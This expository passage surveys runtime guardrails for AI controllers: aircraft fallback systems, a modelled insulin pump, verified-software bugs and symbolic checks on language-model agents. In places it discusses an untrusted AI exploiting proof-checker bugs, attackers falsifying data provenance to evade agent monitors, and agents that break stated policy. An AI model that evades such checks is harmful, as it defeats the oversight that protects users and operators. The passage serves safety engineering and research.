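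These runs provide little independent evidence of safety, because the decision module checks plans with the same kind of model that simulates the flight. They do show that a useful system can be built from two faulty controllers, and how much computation the checks need. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system makes a decision every two seconds. Between decisions, one processor could simulate about 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds for fifteen. If the checks don't finish, the aircraft remain safe but have to follow their stored plans.

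### Blending control instead of switching it

A switch gives the fallback controller full control at once. Engineers can instead reduce the AI's influence gradually as the system approaches a limit. Many such designs use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary. In a common version, every state in the region must have an available command that satisfies

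$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

for some constant $\gamma > 0$. This lets $h$ fall, but more and more slowly as it gets close to zero. If the commands always satisfy the condition, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a system that starts inside the region never leaves it. An aircraft's height above a minimum altitude doesn't qualify as a control barrier function, because no command can satisfy the condition in a steep dive just above the minimum.

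Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get around this by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the current state. Let $h(x) \ge 0$ now mean only that state $x$ is within the limits, and let $h_b(x) \ge 0$ describe a smaller set of states that the backup manoeuvre never leaves. If $\varphi_b(\tau,x)$ is the state after $\tau$ seconds of the manoeuvre, the system's margin is

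$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{h_b(\varphi_b(T,x)),\ \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} h(\varphi_b(\tau,x))\Big\}.$$

If this margin is at least zero, the state is recoverable: the manoeuvre stays within the limits for $T$ seconds and ends in a set where it can continue safely forever. The system then blends the operator's command $k_d$ with the backup command $k_b$:

$$k = (1-\lambda)k_d + \lambda k_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max\{0,h_I\}}.$$

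The constant $\beta$ determines how sharply control shifts. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the operator's command passes through. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a request to roll right at 40 degrees per second and a backup command to roll left at 20 combine into a roll right at 10. On the boundary, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control. The backup manoeuvre can't leave the set of recoverable states, so the system can't cross the boundary.

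This argument assumes that control changes continuously. A computer issues commands at intervals, so without some extra margin the system could cross the boundary before the next command, much as the larger meals skipped the reading of 8.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested the system, called Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They ran fourteen test scenarios over five flights. The X-62A can fly under AI control, but in these tests Guardrails supervised a human pilot instructed to try to break the limits.

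In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above this range and then descend below it, but the aircraft stayed within it. In another, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a boundary around restricted airspace. The guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the geofence and resisted the pilot's attempts to roll towards it for about 25 seconds. The longest test combined a geofence, an altitude floor and limits on acceleration for ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or the floor, even when this meant rolling in the opposite direction to the pilot's command.

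The researchers report success in all fourteen scenarios, but acceleration was an exception because the measured load on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g*. Guardrails had kept its own commands within the limit. That is enough in the model, where the aircraft never overshoots a command, but the real aircraft does overshoot. The researchers say a larger margin or a more detailed model could prevent this.

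The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, as control shifted back and forth. A more aggressive blend would reduce this but give the pilot less control near the floor. Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the floor, which the researchers consider unnecessarily cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex for systems with limited computing power, partly because other safety filters can switch rapidly back and forth and blended control is hard to certify.

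The results with a pilot apply only partly to an AI. The proof doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine gives the commands, but it assumes that the commands vary continuously with the aircraft's state. An AI that chose between a few fixed manoeuvres could violate this assumption. An AI might also find sequences of commands that no pilot would think to try.

### Ground collisions and safety trips

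The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has supervised pilots in regular service since 2014. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 *g*. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet before Auto GCAS rolled it upright and pulled it into a climb.

The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 *g* and then returns control. Because there is only one recovery manoeuvre, checking whether a state is recoverable means checking whether that manoeuvre would clear the ground.

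The US Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft (Castrejon, 2023, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*). In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum (NEWSru.co.il, 2026, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*). All 12 aircraft were F-16s, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, so the count leaves out an F-22 that the system saved in Alaska (Popular Science, *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*).

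This record is strong evidence that automatic takeover can work outside the laboratory. But a count of saves doesn't show how many crashes the system failed to prevent or how often it took over needlessly. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic climbs on 103 flights without a failure.

The X-62A has also flown under AI control, protected by a much older guardrail. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the Air Force and the research agency DARPA first let an AI fly it in late 2022. The aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand it to a human safety pilot. The design dates from the late 1990s, and engineers left it unchanged when they prepared the aircraft for AI.

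Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in the programme that led to a dogfight between an AI and a human in September 2023. Gray said that just after a trip, things still seem to be getting worse, and then they slowly improve. This is how inertia appears to the pilot. The trips have to act early enough to allow for it, so the AI flies within tighter limits than the aircraft could withstand.

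Auto GCAS takes over from a pilot who may be unconscious, while the safety trips rely on an alert pilot to recover the aircraft. No proof can establish that the pilot will recover it, so the safety case for the X-62A also depends on the pilot's training.

### The cost of taking over early

A larger margin protects against faster or less predictable changes, but it leaves the AI less room to act. The Air Force ranked its requirements for Auto GCAS with this tradeoff in mind. According to Shapiro, the top priority is to do no harm, the second is not to interfere with the pilot, and the third is to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a guardrail that kept pulling them up would make some missions impossible.

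The formula for the pump shows what can reduce the margin. Suppose glucose can rise at most $\rho$ units per minute, the sensor measures it every $\tau$ minutes, and insulin is late by $D$ minutes. Then $r = \rho\tau$ and $d = D/\tau$, so

$$r(1+d) = \rho(\tau + D).$$

More frequent measurements reduce $\tau$ but not $D$, so the monitor needs a margin of $\rho D$ even with continuous measurement. Only faster insulin or a slower rise in glucose would shrink that margin and give the AI more room. For an aircraft, a quicker recovery manoeuvre has the same effect as faster insulin.

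Some margins are larger than the physics requires because engineers can prove that only a few of the recoverable states are safe to recover from. Black-Box Simplex addresses this by checking individual plans while the system runs. Another approach is to help the advanced controller avoid takeovers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller does this by passing limited information to the advanced one.

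### When no fallback is safe

All these designs assume that the system starts in a recoverable state, but some systems have no such state. Martin's pump is an example if we add the rule that glucose must never reach 0. The pump can't raise glucose, so a patient who starts at 5 and exercises for five steps without eating reaches 0 whatever doses the pump gives. Enough exercise has the same effect from any starting level, so no state is recoverable and no fallback controller can enforce the rule.

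Designers then have to change the system or the assumptions. A pump that could also raise glucose would give the fallback controller a way to respond. Otherwise, the pump can only warn the patient to eat, and the designers have to assume in the proof that the patient does.

Whether a safe fallback exists often depends on whether the system can stop. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could pull over and a drone could land. For a group of fast fixed-wing aircraft, they suggest flying in circles that don't intersect, to give people time to intervene. Their F-16 model doesn't account for fuel, so the simulated aircraft can circle forever. Real aircraft would have to land before they ran out of fuel, and the stored plan doesn't include a landing.

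## When the model, the sensors or the stated requirement are wrong

The insulin pump proof has a gap, much like the F-16 model, which leaves out fuel. Martin checked only for high glucose, although low glucose can kill faster.

### A rule about only one danger

Suppose the AI injects a unit of insulin at every step, and the patient neither eats nor exercises. Martin's definition of the patient gives this run:

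| Step | Insulin before | Reading | Dose | Insulin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by one, and the AI replaces the insulin straight away, so glucose falls from 5 to 0 in five steps. The monitor keeps sending the readings to the AI because they are all below 8. Every step runs to completion, the system never deadlocks, and FDR's check passes.

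Once glucose reaches 0 with insulin present, the patient in the model can't recover, even if the AI stops dosing and the patient eats. This is because a meal raises glucose only when there is no insulin in the body, and the body uses up insulin only when glucose is above 0. A real patient could raise their glucose by drinking fruit juice. So the listing has an error in its physiology as well as a gap in its requirement. The check reveals neither, because glucose stuck at 0 can never reach 9, and the stated rule therefore counts the patient as safe.

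If the monitor also raises the alert at a reading of 0, the deadlock check fails with a 33-event counterexample. For a patient who never exercises, this is easy to fix by having the monitor switch to the algorithmic doser at a reading of 1 as well as at 8. That doser gives no insulin at readings of 3 or below. Without exercise, the body never holds more than one unit of insulin while glucose is above 0, and it has used up that unit by the time the reading falls to 1. Glucose then stays at 1 until the next meal. If the patient exercises, no change to the dosing is enough, because exercise alone can take glucose to 0.

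### A sensor that reads one unit low

In Martin's model the event *measure* gives the monitor its reading and also stands for the patient's true glucose level. Now suppose the sensor always reports one unit less than the truth. Here the patient eats at every step, and the AI withholds insulin for as long as it has control:

| Step | True glucose | Reading | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
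| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8, takeover | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The takeover comes one step too late. Glucose reaches the danger level and stays there while the patient keeps eating, but the alert never fires because it needs a reading of 9. The deadlock check previously distinguished the safe design from the unsafe one, but now both pass, even though the unsafe pump has no guard, because glucose in the model can't go above 9 and so no reading exceeds 8.

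The modeller can avoid this by separating the body from the sensor. Leaving out the information about meals and exercise, let the patient process output its true glucose on a channel called *level*, and add a sensor that may be right or one unit low:

```
SENSOR = level?g -> ((measure!g -> SENSOR) |~|
                     (measure!max(g-1,0) -> SENSOR))

assert RUN(diff(Events, {level.9})) [T= SYSTEM
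```

The assertion now concerns the patient's glucose instead of the reading. It fails for Martin's monitor and passes if the takeover happens at any reading of 7 or above. In general, if readings can be too low by up to $e$, the last reading before the takeover may hide a true level of $\theta - 1 + e$. The earlier formula for the takeover threshold, with $r$ the largest rise in one step and $d$ the delay of the insulin, becomes

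$$\theta \le 9 - r(1+d) - e.$$

Everything then depends on $e$, which depends on how the sensors are manufactured. In November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they gave falsely low glucose readings. *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warns that such readings over a long period may lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The FDA's first alert, which the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners reproduced in *FDA ALERT*, gave 736 serious injuries and seven deaths as of mid-November. The fault affected about 3 million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*.

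These reports describe harm associated with the sensors but don't establish how many of the injuries the sensors caused. The fault, like the one in the table, makes readings too low, so a pump that relied on such a sensor would wrongly withhold insulin. A designer can't simply compensate by making the pump give more insulin, because sensors can also read too high. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* concerns some earlier Libre 3 sensors that could do so, and a pump that relied on them would overdose the patient.

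GlucOS, the insulin system that compares changes in glucose with calculated changes, would have trouble detecting a constant sensor error. If the true levels are 5, 6, 7 and 8, a sensor that always reads 1 unit too low reports 4, 5, 6 and 7, which rise just as fast. The FDA tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms. A guardrail also needs a second measurement, from a device that is unlikely to share the first one's fault.

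### Where verified software fails

The monitor is a program, and a proof about its design or code does not cover the whole running system. Two studies looked for bugs in software that its developers had already verified.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each is a research prototype that keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent. The researchers reviewed the code, wrote tests, and used a tool that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned unexpected errors. They found 16 bugs:

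| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | – |
| Unverified code that connects the protocol to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Specification | 2 | A test compared a value with itself, in effect, and so always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

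The researchers found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes, which is impressive because they spent more than eight months looking. In a year of bug reports from four mature, unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems have many more features and users. Three prototypes are also a small sample.

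Most of the bugs they did find were in a few hundred lines of connecting code at the edge of the verified part, and nine of those 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. In a guardrail, the equivalent code reads the sensor and passes commands to the pump.

One of the specification bugs is closer to Martin's missing rule about low glucose. IronFleet's servers have a feature that stops them from carrying out a request twice if the network delivers it twice. The researchers switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included the feature. Both sides agree that the proof doesn't cover the feature, and an application that relied on it could return wrong results.

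Fonseca and colleagues recommend damaging a program on purpose to see whether the specification catches the damage. If someone changed the pump's algorithmic doser to inject a unit at every reading, including 0, Martin's check would still pass. This shows that the requirement gives no protection against low glucose.

The other study concerned compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Any disagreement meant that at least one compiler had made an error. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

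The C compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. The testing tool Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in an early stage that the proof didn't cover. Two more came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. After about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, Csmith had found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages, though it had found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler tested.

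Verified code that AI agents wrote shows the same pattern. *lean-zip* is a compression library in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Ten agents wrote it and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In 2026 *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, described an attempt to break the library with about 106 million test runs. The tests found no memory errors in the library's Lean code, but they found a way to crash its archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything, and a memory error in the C++ code that every Lean program runs on.

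Verification has worked well for the code it covers, so an engineer with a verified monitor should concentrate testing on the code around it. Fonseca and colleagues built a test suite for only this surrounding code and the tools, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

### Models that leave room for error

Testing the code doesn't help if the patient departs from the model. The usual remedy is a model that allows more than the world can do, which engineers call a sound over-approximation. In every state $s$ and for every action $a$, the states that can really follow must be among those the model allows:

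$$\mathrm{Post}_{\text{world}}(s,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Post}_{\text{model}}(s,a).$$

The argument is the same as for replacing the AI with RUN. If the guarded system is safe with the more permissive patient model, it is safe with any patient whose behaviour that model includes. A model in which a meal raises glucose by 1 *or* 2 covers people with either response, so the modeller doesn't need to know which kind of person is wearing the pump. However, the guard then has to take over at 7 instead of 8.

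Unlike RUN, a permissive patient model can make every guard fail. If the model allows a meal to raise glucose by 4, the guard takes over from the AI at a reading of 5, which is where the patient starts. If it allows a rise of 9, no takeover is early enough. The proof is certain as long as the model includes the real patient's behavior, but it provides no evidence that the model does.

The system can look for such evidence while it runs. In 2014 Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published ModelPlex, a method for checking that a physical system still matches the model in its safety proof. The model combines a controller's decisions with differential equations for the physical process. From it, ModelPlex derives an arithmetic condition on two successive measurements that is true only if some run of the model leads from the first to the second. The derivation comes with a proof, and a small computer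 can evaluate the condition at every step. If the condition is false, the system switches to its fallback controller.

Suppose a meal without insulin raises a patient's glucose by 2, but the model in the patient's pump allows a rise of only 1. If the reading goes from 5 to 7, the condition fails, and the algorithmic doser takes over in time to cover the next meal. But if the patient's meals fit the model until glucose is at 7, and a larger meal then takes it to 9, the check detects the mismatch only after the harm has happened. ModelPlex therefore also has a version that checks whether an action stays safe until the next measurement under a stated amount of disturbance.

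As long as every check has passed, the safety proof applies to what the system has done so far. This guarantee has no statistical confidence level because it concerns one actual run. It depends on accurate measurements of everything in the condition being checked, but a sensor that always reads one unit low would still pass the checks. An insulin pump can't measure the insulin in the body, so it would have to calculate the amount.

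### Shields learned from samples

When nobody can write down how an environment behaves, a program can estimate its behavior from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for environments where the probability that an action leads to a given next state is unknown. Their method uses samples to calculate a set of possible probabilities, large enough to contain the true ones with a chosen confidence $\delta$, because a single estimate of each probability could be wrong and make the shield unsafe. It then assumes that an adversary picks the worst probabilities in the set at every step.

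The shield enforces a limit $p$ on the total probability of breaking the safety rule. It does so with a budget $y$, which starts at $p$ and is the probability of a violation that the AI may still risk. Before each action $a$ in state $s$, the AI must also state a budget $v(s')$ for every state $s'$ that may follow. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible probability distributions over those states, the shield accepts the action only if

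$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,v(s') \le y.$$

(This formula assumes a finite environment and an AI that doesn't randomise. If the AI randomises, the shield averages the left-hand side over the AI's choices.) Each $v(s')$ must also be large enough that there is a safe way to continue from $s'$.

In the earlier example, a coin toss sends the AI to one of two rooms, and the rule allows harm with probability at most 0.5. An ordinary shield has no information about what the AI would have done in the other room, but here the AI has to commit to a budget for each room before the toss. It can claim 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, or the reverse, and the shield accepts either if the coin is fair.

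Now suppose the samples show only that the coin lands on the left with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A budget of 1 for the left room could mean harm with probability 0.6, so the shield rejects it. The highest budget it accepts is 5/6, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. More samples narrow the range and give the AI more freedom, but slowly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, 185 tosses are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 tosses.

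Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that with confidence $\delta$, an AI under this shield violates the rule with probability at most $p$, both while it learns and afterwards. They also prove that the shield accepts every policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the set. If $p$ is 1% and $\delta$ is 95%, for example, there is a 5% chance that the samples were misleading, in which case the 1% limit may not hold.

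That confidence accounts only for the chance of drawing unrepresentative samples. The calculation doesn't apply if a patient falls ill after the data is collected, or does something that the states don't represent. If the samples come from a simulator, the confidence applies only to the simulator.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

The main dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI is about how far proofs about models can reach. This programme, by Dalrymple and colleagues, would check an AI's outputs against a model of the world. Its advocates hope to do this for systems as large as electricity grids and supply chains.

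Andrew Dickson argued against this in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) quotes the objections and answers them.

Dickson mainly objects that the proofs will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann agrees that they are about models, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can calculate the temperature. Dickson also argues that such proofs need detailed data about the starting state of the world, and Ammann replies that only a model that makes exact predictions needs complete data. The pump example supports Ammann on both points, since a threshold with enough margin protects patients whose exact response to food is unknown. But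 somebody still has to justify the margin, and the recalled glucose sensors show that a margin for measurement error can turn out to be too small.

Physical systems are harder to model than software. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee properties of its onboard program but not that it would land. Ammann replies that a model can leave out most physical detail, and cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that could beat most human players. Its designers trained it in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This is weak support for guarantees because, as Ammann notes, nobody has certified how far the simulated rubber may differ from real rubber. Ammann suggests monitoring the difference during play and switching to a backup controller if it grows, as ModelPlex does.

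Dickson thinks the programme's advocates are promising failure rates of zero, and would find the programme more reasonable if it offered rough estimates instead. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish an upper limit on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats. Robust shielding is an example of this kind of proof, and it shows that the limit may come with a second probability, the chance that the data were misleading.

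Another objection is that any guarantee will hold for only a short time. Ammann answers with Black-Box Simplex, in which the system only needs to check that it can still recover after the next action. This is a good answer where a safe fallback exists, but a short guarantee helps little if nobody can undo the action.

The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Dickson doesn't expect provably safe machines for synthesising DNA. In Ammann's account of the argument, predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole body, molecule by molecule. Ammann instead proposes a cautious test that checks each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and allows the virus only if no pair could let it in. Ammann says that this would also forbid some useful gene therapies and that a full system is beyond current capabilities. The requirement would also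 need more rules, because the test covers viral infection and a DNA sequence might instead code for a toxin that damages cells from outside. Steve Omohundro, who helped write the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, says in the comments on Ammann's post that it would be easier to let a machine make only sequences from an approved list. Proving that the machine keeps to the list requires no model of the human body, but the experts who compile the list have to judge which sequences are safe.

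Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof, with no faulty transistors or hidden back doors. Ammann would bind the proof to the machine cryptographically and use tamper-resistant hardware. Cryptography can show who issued a certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but checking for manufacturing defects still requires physical inspection and testing.

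Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, objects in a comment on the post that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. Ammann does limit the claim in the post, which excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular people do, and presents the approach as a way to contain powerful AI rather than to align its goals. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can build cautious models of rich environments that still permit useful action. The pump that loses its AI at a reading of 5 is a small-scale example of this problem.

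Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring a system while it runs but thinks monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems hasty, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. A lift similarly has both a calculated load limit and an emergency brake. The stronger complaint is that in early 2025 there was no demonstration to assess.

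### Cheaper proofs, and what they leave to do

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched to develop this approach, but the programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) reported that it had abandoned the selection process for its second technical area. The programme also expanded its work on tools, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to include verifying software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme now applies these tools to cybersecurity, with Ammann as its director and Dalrymple as an adviser. The current plan, set out in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, is an open-source toolkit that "fleets of AI agents" would use to produce verified software and other products.

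ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and doesn't concede Dickson's argument. But the change moves the programme towards problems where that argument is weakest, because a rule about memory access or file permissions needs little or no model of the physical world.

AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to prove properties of software. The developers of seL4 spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). The post describes a decompression program in Lean. Several language models could each prove comparable properties of it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The program was small and ran ten times slower than the standard one, and the models had to alter the code to make the proofs easier. The post leaves open whether the method would work as well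 on larger systems.

A larger trial followed within three months. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, which averages nearly 1.5 million per library.

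A program can check those lines, but people have to read the statements they prove. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with theorem proving and argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. The insulin pump example supports this. FDR already checks Martin's model without anyone writing a proof, and a faster prover would not have added the rule about low glucose or revealed that a sensor reads low. Ammann expects AI to help with modelling and specification too, by suggesting parts of a model and generating surprising counterexamples, but wants people to be able to audit the result in case the AI makes mistakes or is working against them.

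An untrusted AI that writes proofs could also exploit errors in the proof checker. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed an error in its kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid. The error could let a malicious program get any statement accepted, including a false one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a different flaw, in which Lean's definition of a text operation disagreed with the compiled code for it. The researchers used that contradiction to derive a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. This flaw was outside the kernel, and a command that lists a proof's assumptions showed that the "proof" relied on the compiler.

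A user can guard against such flaws by inspecting the list of assumptions and running a second, independent checker. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel error, showed that a single proof could exploit both that error and a separate bug in another checker, nanoda. Both bugs have since been fixed. If the AI that a guardrail is meant to contain also writes the guardrail's proof, the designer has to assume that the AI will look for other bugs to exploit.

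## Guardrails for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools. The model writes a function's name and arguments, and a surrounding program called the harness runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Many tools read or change a database, which is much easier to model than a patient because its contents are already symbols and programmers wrote down how each function changes them. But much of what people want from an agent depends on what a text means, which nobody can model exactly.

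### What a check can read exactly

For an airline's booking assistant, the division looks like this:

| Fact | Can ordinary code determine it? |
|---|---|
| Which tool the agent is calling, and with what arguments | yes |
| What the database records about a booking | yes, though the record may be wrong |
| Which calls came earlier | yes, if the harness keeps the log |
| What the passenger meant | no |
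| Whether a reply is truthful or polite | no |

The facts a check relies on must also be available when it runs. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a care robot that a caregiver sends to Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The plan may comply with every policy, but the robot must skip Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. They argue that intent, surroundings and physical movement need separate checks because the information for each becomes available at a different stage. They also list translating informal intent into a verifiable form as an open problem.

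### One rule, from policy text to code

The rule against cancelling partly flown trips in the airline benchmark τ²-Bench applies if "any portion of the flight has already been flown". To turn this wording into a check, a programmer has to settle four points:

1. *Which calls the rule covers.* Cancellation is the obvious one, but a tool that changes flights or issues refunds might have the same effect.
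2. *What "flown" means.* A plane may leave late, or leave without the passenger. Suppose the airline decides that a flight counts as flown once its plane has departed.
3. *Where the facts come from.* The function should read the departure record itself and not accept the agent's account of it.
4. *What happens after a refusal.* The agent should get an error message that explains the rule.

If $F(r)$ is the set of flights in reservation $r$, the condition for a cancellation is

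$$\forall f \in F(r):\ \neg\,\mathrm{departed}(f).$$

The corresponding function might look like this:

```
def cancel(reservation_id):
    with database.exclusive_transaction():
        r = database.load(reservation_id)
        if any(f.departed for f in r.flights):
            return "Refused: part of this trip has been flown."
        r.status = "cancelled"
        return "Cancelled."
```

The exclusive transaction prevents other programs from changing the records until the function finishes. Without it, another program could record a departure after the test but before the cancellation.

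The proof replaces the language model with RUN, the process that may make any call at any time. If this function is the only way to cancel a trip, and no command shell can reach the database, then every cancellation follows a successful test, and no record can change between the test and the cancellation. So no sequence of calls can cancel a trip with a recorded departure, even if an attacker controls the model. But if the airport reports departures ten minutes late, the function can still cancel a trip that began five minutes ago.

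One identity check that Hong and colleagues added to τ²-Bench compares a ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent supplies. This catches accidental errors, but an AI modelled as RUN can supply the owner's ID no matter who is asking. For the proof to cover such an AI, the harness has to take the ID from the customer's login.

Rules that depend on earlier events also need a trustworthy log. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested such rules by replaying recorded agent runs. General-purpose rules caught many attacks, but mostly by recognising the type of action. Where the recordings included the data or timing of earlier events, rules that also used this information were better at distinguishing attacks from normal behaviour. An attacker could defeat these rules by falsifying the record of where data came from, but looking up the origin independently stopped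 the attack the researchers tested. Replays can't show how a live agent would adapt after a refusal.

### How many requirements code can enforce

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of tool-using agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety requirements, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the key term. These two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only seven stated verifiable requirements, and two of those did so only for individual tasks. The remaining five were unclear.

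If a benchmark's requirements are not stated, its answers can conflict. In one task from a benchmark for business software, the agent is supposed to refuse to say whether a potential customer qualifies as a sales lead, because the answer is private. In another task, it is supposed to answer an almost identical question. Hong and colleagues found no single requirement that fits both tasks.

All five benchmarks with general verifiable rules cover agents with a narrow job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules. This makes sense because listing what a booking assistant must never do is far easier than doing the same for an agent with a browser and a command line.

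The researchers then examined individual requirements for three agents: the airline assistant in τ²-Bench, an in-car voice assistant in CAR-bench, and a medical records assistant in MedAgentBench. They looked for six kinds of symbolic guardrail:

| Guardrail | Example for an airline |
|---|---|
| API validation | Check that the ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it |
| Schema constraint | Reject output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
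| Temporal logic | Block other tools until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have the program, not the model, ask the user to confirm |
| Response template | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation |

These guardrails could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, or 74% overall. Of the enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, most often API validation. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control.

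The overall figure depends heavily on the medical policy. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers used language models to write one. In the other two benchmarks, code could enforce 59 of 69 requirements (86%). The researchers classified the requirements by hand. The policies in these three benchmarks may not represent those of real companies.

### Violations and task success

In a third study, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without the symbolic guardrails. The agents' instructions included the full policy in both cases. In the unguarded runs, the checks recorded violations but did not block the calls.

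| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, unguarded | Tasks completed, unguarded | Tasks completed, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

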